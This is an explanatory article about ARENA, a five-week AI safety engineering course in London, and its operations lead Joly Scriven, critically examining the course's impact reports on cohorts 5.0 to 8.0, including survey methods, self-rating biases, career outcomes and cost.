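# Joly Scriven and ARENA's impact reports on training alignment engineers

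## Joly Scriven, ARENA and the impact reports

Joly Scriven is operations lead of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a five-week course in London for people who want to do technical work on AI safety. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment, a part of AI safety, is the problem of getting such systems to pursue the aims people intend. After each cohort, the staff publish an impact report evaluating the course, and Scriven wrote or co-wrote the reports on the fifth to eighth cohorts (ARENA 5.0 to 8.0). Courses like this are a form of field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people in a field rather than doing its research. It is hard to know whether field-building works, and ARENA uses these four reports to try to find out.

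Scriven came to the job from philosophy and grantmaking. In a job-seeker's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good they can, Scriven described a recent master's degree in Philosophy and Public Policy, with a dissertation on strong longtermism, roughly the view that an action's effects on the far future matter most in judging it. Scriven had worked as a grants associate at Longview Philanthropy, processing grants and assisting the chief executive, and was partway through a 12-week introduction to AI safety from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Scriven was looking for work in operations, governance, research or writing.

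ARENA's report on its fourth cohort, which met in September and October 2024, opened with an advertisement for an operations lead. Gracie Green had run operations for that cohort. When the fifth began in April 2025, Scriven was operations lead and James Hindmarch, who had worked on the curriculum for the fourth cohort, was programme lead. Both were still in those roles for the eighth.

### From a six-week bootcamp to the present course

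Callum McDougall, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, founded ARENA. The second cohort met for six weeks from May 2023 in the Moorgate WeWork offices, which ARENA told applicants it would share with the research mentoring programme SERI MATS (now MATS). McDougall and Kathryn O'Rourke evaluated that cohort. They traced the curriculum to Jacob Hilton's earlier deep-learning curriculum and an earlier machine-learning bootcamp by the research group Redwood Research, and planned a move to cheaper desks at a new shared office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). In *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) then invited applications for a four-week course at LISA from January 2024. Eleven people took part. The next cohort, ARENA 4.0, was three times that size and ran a week longer.

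LISA is a London charity near Old Street. When advertising for a chief executive, it described its main project as a co-working space for AI safety. Residents include BlueDot Impact and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Several other training programmes use the building, as do individual researchers with ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities. ARENA's participants therefore spend their five weeks among people already working in the field they hope to enter.

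There are about 30 places. ARENA told applicants for 8.0 that it pays no stipend but covers reasonable travel to and from London, accommodation and meals, and helps with visas. Someone with a job still needs five weeks of leave. Applicants need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and they get preparatory reading and exercises a few weeks before the start.

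### The five weeks

ARENA's first week, Week 0, is an optional refresher on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on very many numbers that training gradually adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Participants practise with PyTorch, a standard software library for building these networks, and study backpropagation, the method for calculating how much each number contributed to an error. Five of the 28 participants in ARENA 5.0 skipped this week, and only two did in 8.0.

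Week 1 covers transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a model. Participants build a transformer before they analyze one. In one exercise, they replicate a well-known study that identified which components of a small language model choose the right name to complete a sentence about two people.

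Week 2 covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Participants write two standard algorithms, DQN (deep Q-network) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation). DQN learns to predict how much future reward each available action will bring, and picks the one with the most. PPO directly adjusts how the system acts, in small steps so that one bad update does not undo earlier learning. Participants then move on to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward is based on people's preferences between a language model's answers.

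In Week 3, participants build evaluations (evals) of language models, which test for potentially dangerous capabilities and tendencies. They start with threat modelling (thinking through what harm a model could cause, and how) and write a multiple-choice test with a language model's help. Then they build and test agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps. Much of this work uses Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute. ARENA added the week for 4.0. For 5.0, it swapped the order of evaluations and reinforcement learning, and saw no substantial difference in how participants engaged with either.

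The last week is for the capstone project, a short piece of research that often begins by replicating a published result. Participants in 4.0 found the end of the course rather abrupt, so since 5.0 the last week has also covered careers, with talks from people in the field and one-to-one conversations with former participants.

The material changes between cohorts. Before ARENA 8.0, McDougall wrote a new chapter on what ARENA calls alignment science. One exercise covers emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In another, participants build a small version of Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour. ARENA also added material to each of the first three main weeks, so comparing 8.0 with earlier cohorts partly means comparing different courses.

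Most days begin with a lecture. Participants then work through exercises by pair programming, typically with one person typing while the other checks the code and makes suggestions. Teaching assistants help pairs that get stuck. David Quarel was head teaching assistant for all four cohorts. The other assistants changed over time and included Nicky Pochinkov, who also looked after the computing infrastructure from 6.0 on. By 8.0, participants could call for help with a "summon TA" function in the chat app Slack. One of them wrote, "Nicky always starts running to come and answer a question we had."

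### The criteria and the reports

Each of the four reports judges the course against the same success criteria:

1. recruit strong participants;
2. teach them the machine-learning skills that AI safety work needs;
3. connect them with the existing AI safety community;
4. speed their move into AI safety careers.

The list has changed slightly over time. For 2.0, O'Rourke and McDougall had three goals, the last of which was to help participants form their own views about rival approaches to alignment. In 4.0, the criterion about community also included making AI safety seem a legitimate and compelling field to work in. ARENA had dropped both aims by 5.0 and has kept the wording nearly constant since, which makes the four reports easier to compare.

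ARENA set no pass mark for any of the criteria. Its own staff judged ARENA 5.0 and 6.0 "highly successful" and 7.0 "extremely successful", based on surveys that participants filled in before the first day and on the last day.

| Cohort | Course dates | Participants | Report produced by | Reviewed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 28 April–30 May 2025 | 28 | Scriven and Hindmarch | James Fox |
| 6.0 | 1 September–3 October 2025 | 27 | Scriven | Hindmarch and Fox |
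| 7.0 | 5 January–6 February 2026 | 29 | Scriven | Hindmarch |
| 8.0 | 25 May–26 June 2026 | 26 | Scriven | Hindmarch |

The figure for 8.0 excludes one person who started the course but did not finish it. ARENA later announced a ninth cohort for October and November 2026.

Everyone in the last two columns worked for ARENA or advised it, and Fox had been its director during 4.0. The reports are therefore self-evaluations, and Scriven's position is slightly odd because some of the ratings are of Scriven's own work. Scriven also posted the calls for applicants for 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0 on LessWrong, the forum where ARENA posts the reports, so the same person was publicising the course and writing up its results. That is a reason to read the reports' adjectives with some care. The reports do include complaints, though, and quite a few of those Scriven recorded are about operations.

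### Housing, paperwork and pairs

Housing has caused the most trouble. Several participants in 4.0 complained of maintenance problems and long journeys to the office, and some felt that this had affected their learning. For 5.0, ARENA increased the housing budget, booked much earlier and had someone visit each property beforehand to check its comfort, cleanliness and distance from LISA. ARENA offered the cohort's average daily attendance of 96% as a sign that these changes had worked. This is weak evidence about housing, because ARENA had given no attendance figure for 4.0 and people miss class for many reasons.

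For 6.0, ARENA again booked Airbnb flats within about 30 minutes of LISA by public transport. It judged them adequate but decided to stop using them because private landlords were unpredictable, first-choice flats were not always available, and some participants had longer commutes than others. ARENA planned instead to put everyone in corporate-style accommodation within about 20 minutes of the office, and did so for 7.0 at Staycity Dalston. This cost slightly more than the flats, but participants liked the building, and ARENA found that living in one place helped residents get to know each other outside the course.

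For 8.0, ARENA again housed the cohort in a single block, ARK Canary Wharf, but the commute to LISA rose to 40 minutes door to door. Participants praised the gym, pool and study space. However, London had a series of heatwaves during the course, the rooms had no air conditioning, and people slept badly. Several also thought a closer building would have brought the group together more, a benefit ARENA had valued at Dalston. ARENA noted that high summer demand for group accommodation in London raises prices and narrows the choice. It now intends to require air conditioning for summer cohorts and to give more weight to distance.

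Other problems were easier to fix. Participants in 4.0 found a month's notice too short for arranging five weeks away, so ARENA has since told successful applicants about six weeks ahead. After complaints about paperwork, it introduced software for travel bookings and reimbursements in 5.0, and received no similar complaints that time. Visa problems continued, and were part of the reason 5.0 had fewer than the intended 30 participants.

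The operations team also collects feedback during the course, while it can still act on it. At the end of each day, participants scan a QR code and fill in a form that takes about two minutes. They can raise concerns or make requests in their own words, and they answer questions about that day's pair programming. Since 6.0, ARENA has reported using those answers in a purpose-built algorithm that tries to match each participant with the people they work with best. ARENA wrote after both 6.0 and 7.0 that the approach had "already shown benefits", but it has not explained how the algorithm weighs the answers or compared its pairs with random ones. In 8.0, participants disagreed about pair programming more than any other part of the course, although many called it the most valuable format for the material. Some wanted to book individual sessions with teaching assistants on the harder days, which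 ARENA is considering.

At the end of each course participants rate, out of 10, how well ARENA ran logistically. The averages were 9.5 for 5.0, 9.6 for 6.0, 9.7 for 7.0 and 9.4 for 8.0. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement to show, and the average fell by only 0.3 in 8.0, even though that cohort slept badly in hot rooms. The share of perfect scores changed more, from 21 of 27 participants in 6.0 and 23 of 29 in 7.0 to only 15 of 26 in 8.0. Housing is the obvious explanation, but the ratings can't confirm it because the question covers logistics as a whole. The written complaints have probably been more useful than the ratings in helping ARENA decide what to change.

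## How the reports measure what participants learn

Nearly everything ARENA knows about what participants learn comes from surveying them. Since ARENA 5.0, the surveys before and after the course have covered the same subjects so that staff can compare the answers. Participants answer most questions with a rating out of 10. The scale runs from 1 for a complete beginner to 10 for a complete expert when they rate skills, and from total disagreement to total agreement when they rate statements. Other questions are multiple-choice or open-ended.

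Staff sort the written answers into themes by highlighting key words, looking for recurring ideas and reviewing the resulting themes. They then count how many participants mentioned each theme. Each participant counts only once per theme but can count towards several themes.

For 4.0, ARENA used a different method, asking participants to rate their confidence in particular technical tasks only at the end, on a scale out of 7. Their average ratings were 5.6 for interpretability tasks, 5.4 for reinforcement learning and 6.0 for evaluations. Without scores from the start, we can't tell how much of that confidence participants already had, so these figures can't be compared with later ones.

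### ARENA 5.0 before and after

The 28 participants in ARENA 5.0 rated their skill in mechanistic interpretability at 3.4 on average before the course and 6.1 at the end. Their average ratings rose from 3.2 to 6.4 for reinforcement learning and from 3.9 to 7.5 for evaluations. Ratings rose less for the topics in the optional first week, as ARENA expected of a refresher. They went from 6.8 to 8.4 for neural networks and from 5.0 to 7.4 for PyTorch.

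Participants also rated their confidence in specific tasks, rather than whole subjects, and these ratings rose more. Confidence in designing an evaluation of a language model went from 4.2 to 9.0, the biggest rise in the survey. Confidence in building a DQN agent went from 4.0 to 8.2, and in identifying a circuit (a group of model components that together perform some function) from 4.0 to 8.0.

Task questions are probably the better measure. The scale for "How good are you at reinforcement learning?" has no natural top, and the top may seem further away as someone learns more. Whether someone could build a DQN agent is a clearer question. However, participants had just done these tasks with a partner beside them and teaching assistants on call, so a 9 for designing evaluations suggests that they expect to manage something like the course exercises again. Participants weren't asked the harder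 question of whether they could design a good evaluation for an employer.

### The four cohorts compared

| Cohort | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Enjoyment | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| 7.0 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| 8.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

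Average ratings rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points in every subject and every cohort. This is the most reliable result in the reports. The differences between cohorts are much harder to interpret.

ARENA called 7.0's learning results the best since the current staff took over. That cohort finished with the highest scores in all three subjects, but it also started highest in reinforcement learning and evaluations, and the 5.0 cohort gained slightly more in both. The 7.0 cohort gained the most only in interpretability.

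Enjoyment doesn't track learning very closely either. Participants in ARENA 8.0 gave the lowest enjoyment score, 8.8, yet their gains were close to those of 5.0. The teaching score fell from 9.3 in 5.0 to 8.7 in 6.0, although the staff were largely the same. ARENA attributed the drop mainly to differing tastes in teaching style. In 8.0, around ten of the 26 participants criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, while a similar number praised them.

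The cohorts are also small. If individual ratings typically fall about two points from the average, the average for a cohort of 27 is uncertain by roughly 0.4 points, and the difference between two such cohorts by more than 0.5. Gains of around 3 points are much larger than this uncertainty, but most of the differences between cohorts in the table are not.

The starting scores are also hard to interpret. ARENA took the higher self-ratings in 7.0 as a sign that the cohort was particularly strong, which matched its first impressions. Starting scores were lower in 8.0, although ARENA considered that intake its most competitive and most academically senior. It concluded that doctoral researchers from outside AI safety were probably more aware of what they didn't know. Both explanations are plausible, but if a low rating can reflect modesty, the ratings aren't a good measure of ability.

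Subject scores sometimes rose more than task scores. In 7.0, the score for evaluations as a subject rose by 3.4 points, while confidence in designing them rose by 2.9, from 6.4 to 9.3. The high starting score left little room to rise, but that can't fully explain the result in 8.0, where the task score rose only from 5.0 to 8.1. Some participants in that cohort wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, which may be part of the reason. ARENA described reinforcement learning as 8.0's largest gain. This is true of the task questions, where confidence in building a PPO agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6, but among the subject scores, evaluations rose more than reinforcement learning.

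Some of the published figures also disagree with each other:

- The report on 6.0 gives that cohort's enjoyment as 8.9, but the report on 7.0 gives it as 8.7, which was 6.0's score for teaching.
- In its section on selection, the report on 6.0 gives starting scores of 3.4, 3.2 and 3.9. Those are 5.0's scores. The section on learning has 3.7, 3.2 and 4.2, which the table above uses.
- ARENA called 6.0's teaching score of 8.7 its highest ever, then noted a little further on that 5.0 had scored 9.3.
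- Interpretability in 8.0 ends at 6.4 in the summary and 6.3 in the body of the report.

The second and third look like text left over from the previous report. None of these errors changes the overall findings, but a reader who took 6.0's starting scores from the wrong section would overstate its gains in interpretability and evaluations by 0.3 points each.

### How long would it take alone?

A rise in skill doesn't show that a course was worth attending, because participants could have studied the same material at home. ARENA publishes its curriculum online. It therefore asks participants how many weeks they would have needed to reach the same standard by themselves. The averages for each week of the course were:

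| Cohort | Fundamentals | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| 7.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 9.6 |

The estimates for 5.0 add up to 9.3 weeks of self-study (2.2 + 3.1 + 2.7 + 1.3), compared with four taught weeks. The total excludes the last week because it has no set material. On these estimates, the course teaches the material a little over twice as fast as self-study. For 4.0, ARENA reported a total of 10.2 weeks, although its weekly figures add up to 10.8. Counting people who skipped the optional week as zero for that week would explain the lower total, but ARENA didn't explain the difference.

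Evaluations week saves the least time. One week of teaching replaces 1.3 to 1.6 weeks of self-study, a saving of one and a half to three working days, whereas interpretability in ARENA 5.0 saved more than two weeks. Participants in 5.0 said evaluations was the part they could most easily have studied on their own. Those in 8.0 gave similar feedback, and often found the exercises less polished than earlier exercises and slower to show them whether they were on track.

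Yet evaluations also had the highest final score of the three subjects in every cohort, and the largest gain in 5.0. So participants felt they had learned most in the subject where they least needed the course. The self-study estimates suggest that ARENA adds more by teaching interpretability and reinforcement learning, where people are more likely to get stuck, but before-and-after scores alone would make evaluations look like the course's greatest success.

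The estimates are guesses about how long participants would have taken to learn the material alone, and ARENA does not specify whether a week means a full working week. The interpretability figure fell from 3.2 weeks in ARENA 7.0 to 2.4 in 8.0, a drop that ARENA noted but did not explain. Some participants in 8.0 reported that they and others had got only about halfway through that week's material, so their estimates may have covered less material.

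A more basic problem is that the question assumes people would finish the material on their own. One participant in 8.0 thought the main benefit of the course was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. Another doubted that they would have learned even a tenth of it alone, and a participant in 5.0 had tried the material at home and was losing momentum after the first week. Without the five-week course, people like these would probably have abandoned the exercises, so an estimate in weeks understates what ARENA did for them. ARENA regards helping people finish as a key part of what its in-person courses add, but it has no figure for how many participants would have given up.

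### The most valuable gain

On the last day, ARENA also asks participants to describe the most valuable thing they gained. In ARENA 5.0, 13 of the 23 people who answered mentioned machine-learning skills and knowledge, and nine mentioned meeting talented and like-minded people. Seven mentioned being better able to teach themselves in future, and six mentioned confidence to take on technical AI safety work.

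ARENA changed how it calculated the percentages after 5.0, so the published figures for later cohorts aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. For 5.0, it divided each count by the number of people who answered. From 6.0 on, it divided by the total number of mentions, which is larger because many people mention more than one thing. The published figure for skills fell from 57% in 5.0 to 24% in 6.0. Using the number of people throughout, the share who mentioned skills was 57% in 5.0, 42% in 6.0, 48% in 7.0 and 69% in 8.0. For personal connections, the figures were 39%, 54%, 41% and 46%.

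The share of respondents whose answers were counted under confidence changed the most, falling from half in ARENA 6.0 to 19% in 8.0. This drop is hard to interpret because the themes aren't clearly separated. An answer like "I can now approach a research paper without fear" could count under skills or confidence, and ARENA doesn't report having a second person sort the answers independently.

Skills, connections and confidence accounted for 82% of the mentions in 7.0 and 90% in 8.0. ARENA found the 7.0 figure encouraging because these themes match its stated mission. But those three made up most of the themes it counted, so a high share was likely. The ranking of themes is more informative. Connections came first in 6.0 and skills in the other three cohorts, and in all four at least a third of those who answered mentioned the people they had met, a benefit that online material can't easily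 provide.

### When the standard changes

Before-and-after self-ratings only work if people use the same standard both times, and a course can change that standard. Suppose someone has read a few interpretability papers and rates their skill at 5. Five weeks later they know far more, including how much they had been missing, and rate themselves at 6. The surveys record a gain of 1. If they rated their starting level again, they might now call it a 3, which would make the gain 3. The two-point difference between the original 5 and the revised 3 is the response shift. In extreme cases, *Back to the future* (2020) points out, people can rate themselves lower after a course even though their abilities have improved.

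In *Response-Shift Bias*, Howard (1980) reviewed research on the problem and warned that it can distort the results of even a proper experiment. A comparison group doesn't solve it, because the people who take the course may change their standard while the others keep theirs.

Some participants in 6.0 noticed this. They told ARENA that their scores might understate their progress, since they had not known at the start how much there was to learn. ARENA accepted the point, called the problem difficult to solve robustly, and referred readers in a footnote to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who perform badly tend to overrate their performance. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) gives an example from a medical placement, where trainees at the bottom of the class thought they were earning a B plus. Response shift is a related but different effect,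 in which a person's scale changes between two estimates, and it can affect strong performers too.

For 7.0, ARENA added a question asking participants how accurately, in hindsight, they had assessed their knowledge before the course. Roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated it, underestimated it or got it about right. In 8.0, most thought they had been broadly accurate, a significant minority thought they had underestimated their knowledge, and only two thought they had overestimated it.

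This doesn't fit well with the explanation in 6.0. The surveys understate what people learn if they overrate themselves at the start, and overstate it if they underrate themselves, which was the more common mistake in 8.0. Neither result shows a large bias across a whole cohort. But the question covers only the direction of the error, not its size, so ARENA can't use the answers to correct the scores.

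### Re-rating and testing

One easy remedy is for ARENA to ask participants on the last day, after they have rated their present skill, to rate their starting level again by the standard they now use. Subtracting this second starting score from the final score gives a gain measured on a single scale. Evaluators call this a retrospective pretest, and Howard recommended it in 1980.

Nakonezny and Rodgers (2005), in *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest*, tested the retrospective pretest on 240 students at a university in Texas. About half were taking a course that included lectures on the epidemiology of infectious disease, and the rest a different health course. Students rated their knowledge from 0 to 5 and took a ten-question multiple-choice test. Both measures rose among those who attended the lectures, and neither rose in the comparison class. When students later re-rated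 their starting level, those who had attended the lectures lowered it by 0.16 points on average, and the comparison class lowered it by 0.30. Since the comparison class hadn't heard the lectures, a lower second rating doesn't necessarily mean that teaching has changed someone's standard.

Gains measured from the re-rated starting level agreed somewhat better with test gains than gains from ordinary before-and-after ratings did, but the correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With either method, self-rated gains were a poor guide to which students had learned most.

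The correction may also be small. *Assessment of two different types of bias*, a study of undergraduate medical students, found that re-rated starting levels were lower than the originals but changed the measured gain by only about 3 percentage points. Re-rating can also introduce errors, because people may misremember where they began. Global Family Research Project's *The Retrospective Pretest* adds that participants may report learning, whether or not it happened, to make the organisers look good.

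ARENA's surveys already carry that last risk, because its own staff run them. The staff can also link at least some answers to names, since ARENA reported how the youngest and oldest members of 6.0 rated their enjoyment. Having an outside evaluator collect answers anonymously would remove much of the doubt.

A scored test is the stronger remedy. ARENA could set short problems before the course and comparable ones at the end, such as finding the bug in a reinforcement-learning program or criticising a badly designed evaluation. Someone who didn't know when each answer was written could mark them. The tests would take time from a crowded timetable, and people can do well on a test that closely resembles the exercises without being able to do research. But they would at least measure participants' abilities directly instead of relying on self-assessment.

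A test alone still wouldn't show how much of the improvement was due to ARENA. That would require a comparison group, such as people who accepted places but couldn't attend, taking the same tests five weeks apart. Few of them would probably learn to build a PPO agent in that time without a course. The comparison would be more useful for checking the self-study estimates, particularly for evaluations, where the claimed saving is only a few days.

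After ARENA's second cohort in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall proposed measuring success in each part of the course by something other than self-reporting. They also wanted to evaluate every capstone project on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and engineering quality. The reports on ARENA 5.0 to 8.0 contain no scores of either kind.

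## Career outcomes and cost

ARENA's fourth criterion is speeding participants' move into AI safety careers. The evidence for it is not the firmest ARENA has, mainly because ARENA asks about jobs on the last day of the course, when few people have had time to find one. It should be the firmest, since it is easier to check whether someone has a job than whether they can design a good evaluation.

### Where participants stood on the last day

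| Cohort | Participants | Confirmed full-time role | In a hiring process | Applying | Planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 28 | 8 | not given | 13 | 6 |
| 6.0 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 15 | 8 |
| 7.0 | 29 | none reported | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| 8.0 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

A confirmed role is a full-time position in AI safety that starts or continues within four months of the course. ARENA said that in 5.0 these were mainly positions as research scientists or PhD students.

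The categories for ARENA 6.0 overlap. ARENA counted 23 of the 27 people as applying for roles or planning to apply, and three of the other four already had confirmed roles. One person with a confirmed role was therefore still looking, and only one person had neither a role nor plans to apply for one.

In its report on 7.0, ARENA's summary lists 24 people as applying or planning to apply, but the figures in the body add up to 25. The summary is probably right, because 24 plus the four people in hiring processes and one part-time alignment worker who didn't want to go full-time equals 29, the size of the cohort. The body's 25 and the four in hiring processes already total 29, without counting the part-time worker.

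In ARENA 8.0, the four groups account for 25 of the 26 participants. ARENA listed the last person as not planning to pursue AI safety roles, although it also reported that this person intended to work at the intersection of AI safety and biosecurity.

Across the four cohorts, 18 of 110 participants (16%) finished with a confirmed role, and most of them had it when they arrived. All six offers in ARENA 8.0 predated the course, as did most of the eight in 5.0, and ARENA gave no dates for the four in 6.0. Therefore, between zero and seven people started without a full-time AI safety role and finished with one.

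The confirmed roles may reflect whom ARENA admitted more than what the course did for them. The two cohorts with the most confirmed roles were 5.0, which included eight alignment researchers, and 8.0, which included eight people from AI safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA counted only one alignment researcher in 6.0 and three AI safety researchers in 7.0. The 7.0 cohort was the only one with no confirmed roles, though ARENA judged it "extremely successful".

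### What ARENA takes credit for

ARENA was open about the timing of the offers, but its commentary sometimes claimed more than the facts supported. In the body of its report on 5.0, ARENA gave the figure of eight confirmed positions and then remarked how rewarding it was to see the programme give people the skills to go directly into technical work. It mentioned only in the summary that most of the eight already had their offers. ARENA also called the outcomes of 8.0 "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool" and put the dates of the six offers in a footnote.

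The course may still have helped these people. Those in ARENA 5.0 came largely because they expected the material to make them better at the jobs they were about to start. Someone who joins a research group already able to debug a training run could save colleagues a good deal of time, but a count of jobs doesn't measure how well people do them.

ARENA attributes far fewer outcomes to its course than the table lists. It attributed no particular job or application to the course in 5.0. In 6.0, it said that at least two participants were in hiring processes as a result of the course and that one had found a part-time AI safety role through it. It said that one of the four hiring processes in 7.0 and two of the six in 8.0 came directly from being at ARENA. The total for 110 participants is at least five hiring processes and one part-time job.

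ARENA described the two people in 8.0 as "counterfactual placements", but they were still in hiring processes and had not yet been placed. Calling a placement counterfactual also implies that the person wouldn't otherwise have got a similar job, and these participants had reported only that their current applications came from being at ARENA or LISA. If each had a one-in-four chance of an offer, and half of those who got one would have found comparable work anyway, the two hiring processes would lead to an expected 0.25 additional hires (2 × 0.25 × 0.5). Those probabilities are invented, but any realistic ones give a number well below two.

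If the employer would have filled the post anyway, the gain to the field is how much more the ARENA participant contributes in it than the next-best candidate would have, plus whatever that candidate does instead. This gain could be large where employers struggle to find anyone suitable, and close to zero where several good people apply for each post.

The last-day count could also be much too low. Someone who applies in the following month and passes a technical interview because of what they learned owes the job partly to ARENA, but doesn't appear in these figures. ARENA made this point about 8.0 and expected its contribution to become clearer over the following months.

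### Confidence that AI safety is the right field

Before and after the course, participants also rate how confident they are that AI safety is the right field for them. At the end, they rate how much ARENA has strengthened their position to work in it.

| Cohort | Right field, before | Right field, after | Change | Stronger position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 7.9 | 8.4 | +0.5 | 8.9 |
| 6.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 8.7 |
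| 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 | +0.4 | 9.1 |
| 8.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | +1.3 | 8.6 |

ARENA highlighted the rise in confidence in the 8.0 cohort, which was about three times the rise in 7.0. Both cohorts finished at 8.7, so the rise was larger only because 8.0, which had many researchers from other fields, started 0.9 points lower. Of the four cohorts, 8.0 gave the lowest rating for being in a stronger position, and 7.0, which had the smallest rise in confidence, gave the highest.

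ARENA concluded from the rises in average confidence in 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0 that the course lets people test their fit for AI safety. A rising average doesn't show this, because a good test of fit should make some people more confident and others less, and five weeks in a friendly office full of AI safety researchers might raise almost anyone's enthusiasm. The number of people whose confidence fell would be more informative. ARENA gave that number for 4.0, where two of the 33 had become less certain. It expected a few such cases in any cohort, as a sign that the material was technical and difficult enough to be a real test. For 8.0 it reported instead that 18 of the 26 had changed their career goals at least partly, four of them significantly, but it didn't say in which direction.

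ARENA regards a loss of confidence as an "equally useful outcome". This is sensible, because someone who finds out in five weeks that they dislike the work avoids giving up a career for it, and an employer avoids hiring a person who will soon leave. But if ARENA counts both a rise and a fall in confidence as success, no result could count as failure. The test should be whether people made the right decision, which takes longer to find out. ARENA could ask participants a year later whether they are glad they stayed or regret leaving.

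### What happens afterwards

None of the four reports includes a follow-up count of how many people from an earlier cohort found work. Information about later careers is scattered, and the clearest case is Liza Tennant. Tennant took part in 5.0 and gave that cohort a guest talk on reinforcement learning, the subject of Tennant's doctoral research at University College London. By September 2025, when ARENA invited Tennant back to speak to the 6.0 cohort, Tennant was a researcher at Google DeepMind. This is the sort of career ARENA hopes for, but it is a weak example of the course's effect, since a participant who can lecture the others on part of the syllabus was probably very employable already.

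When ARENA advertised for applicants to 6.0, it said that people from the first five cohorts had become AI safety engineers at Apollo Research, at METR (which evaluates what advanced AI models can do) and at the UK's AI Security Institute. Others had started organisations or joined the research programmes MATS and LASR Labs. ARENA gave no totals, so the list doesn't show how common these outcomes were. At least 72 people had taken part by then, counting only the third, fourth and fifth cohorts.

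In its call for summer 2026 applicants, LASR Labs cited 90% of its alumni when describing what people from earlier cohorts had gone on to do. That figure isn't comparable with ARENA's 16%, which was measured on the last day of the programme. LASR Labs also runs for 13 weeks rather than five, and its participants work in teams of three or four, under an experienced researcher, to write an academic-style paper that they can show to employers. It looks for people who want to join a technical AI safety team within a year. Such a programme would probably have a higher employment rate than ARENA even if neither affected anyone's prospects.

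MATS and LASR Labs both take ARENA alumni, and some ARENA 8.0 participants had recently finished another fellowship. If someone goes from ARENA to LASR Labs to a job at Apollo Research, both programmes can truthfully report that hire as a success, so adding up their reported successes would count it twice.

Any alumni percentage also depends on who answers the survey. Suppose ARENA wrote to all 28 members of 5.0, 14 replied, and 12 of those had AI safety jobs. The rate among those who replied would be 86%, but the rate for the whole cohort could be from 43%, if none of the others had such a job, to 93%, if all of them did. Alumni with AI safety jobs are probably more likely to reply. ARENA could narrow the range by looking up the rest on LinkedIn or staff pages, which is feasible for such small cohorts.

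### Either side of the admission line

To estimate how much it changes participants' careers, ARENA needs to know what happened to similar people who didn't attend. A complete list of alumni jobs wouldn't be enough, because ARENA selects people who are likely to do well anyway.

People who accept a place and then withdraw are not a very good comparison group for participants. One person selected for ARENA 6.0 dropped out to take a job elsewhere, and withdrawals for that reason make the group look more employable than it otherwise would.

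Rejected applicants are a more promising comparison group, provided that ARENA uses only those near the admission line. It already puts candidates through a coding test and interviews. If staff ranked the finalists before making offers, the last 20 people to get in and the first 20 to miss out should be very similar, apart from the offer. A year later, ARENA could find out how many in each group were working in AI safety. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

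Suppose 12 of the 20 applicants just above the admission line had AI safety jobs after a year, compared with 9 of the 20 just below it. The difference of 15 percentage points (60% minus 45%) estimates the effect of being offered a place. Some people decline their offers, though. ARENA selected 35 people for 8.0, and 27 of them (77%) started. If the same share of those offered places near the line started, and no rejected applicants got in later, the effect of attending would be about 19 points (15 ÷ 0.77).

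One cohort would be far too small to detect this effect. With 20 people in each group, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 16 points, as much as the effect itself. Pooling five cohorts of that size would put 100 people in each group and reduce the typical chance variation to about 7 points, which would make a 15-point difference reasonably convincing.

The result would apply to borderline applicants, who might benefit either more or less than the strongest ones. Some rejected applicants would go to other programmes, but that isn't a flaw, because it is part of what would have happened without ARENA. The main practical difficulty would probably be getting replies from rejected applicants. Public career profiles would help here too.

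### What the course costs

In the comments under the report on ARENA 4.0, one reader congratulated the team but objected that nobody could judge whether the course was cost-effective compared with other training programmes without knowing how much it cost. The reader also challenged ARENA's description of the course as a comparatively low-cost way for people to test their fit, because five weeks with all expenses paid seemed expensive next to a hackathon run by Apart Research, another AI safety organisation.

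ARENA replied that it was confident its course was among the most cost-effective in technical AI safety. It said its participants were highly selected and that each additional one cost relatively little because it paid no stipend. Four of the 33 had moved straight into AI safety roles, and 24 more were pursuing them. ARENA considered losing two people from the field a low rate, since technical work doesn't suit everyone. It added that a hackathon was only a brief introduction, whereas ARENA gave people four weeks of thorough training and then a project.

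The last point is fair, but the others are not conclusive. Strict selection can make a course less cost-effective if the people it selects would have entered the field without it. The four who moved into roles are evidence for the course only if it helped them get those roles. A second reader asked whether it had, noting how quickly they must have got through hiring. The low cost of an additional participant is a reason to fill an empty place, but a funder deciding whether to pay for the course needs to know the full cost, including staff and teaching. Participants also bear some of the cost, because many give up five weeks' pay.

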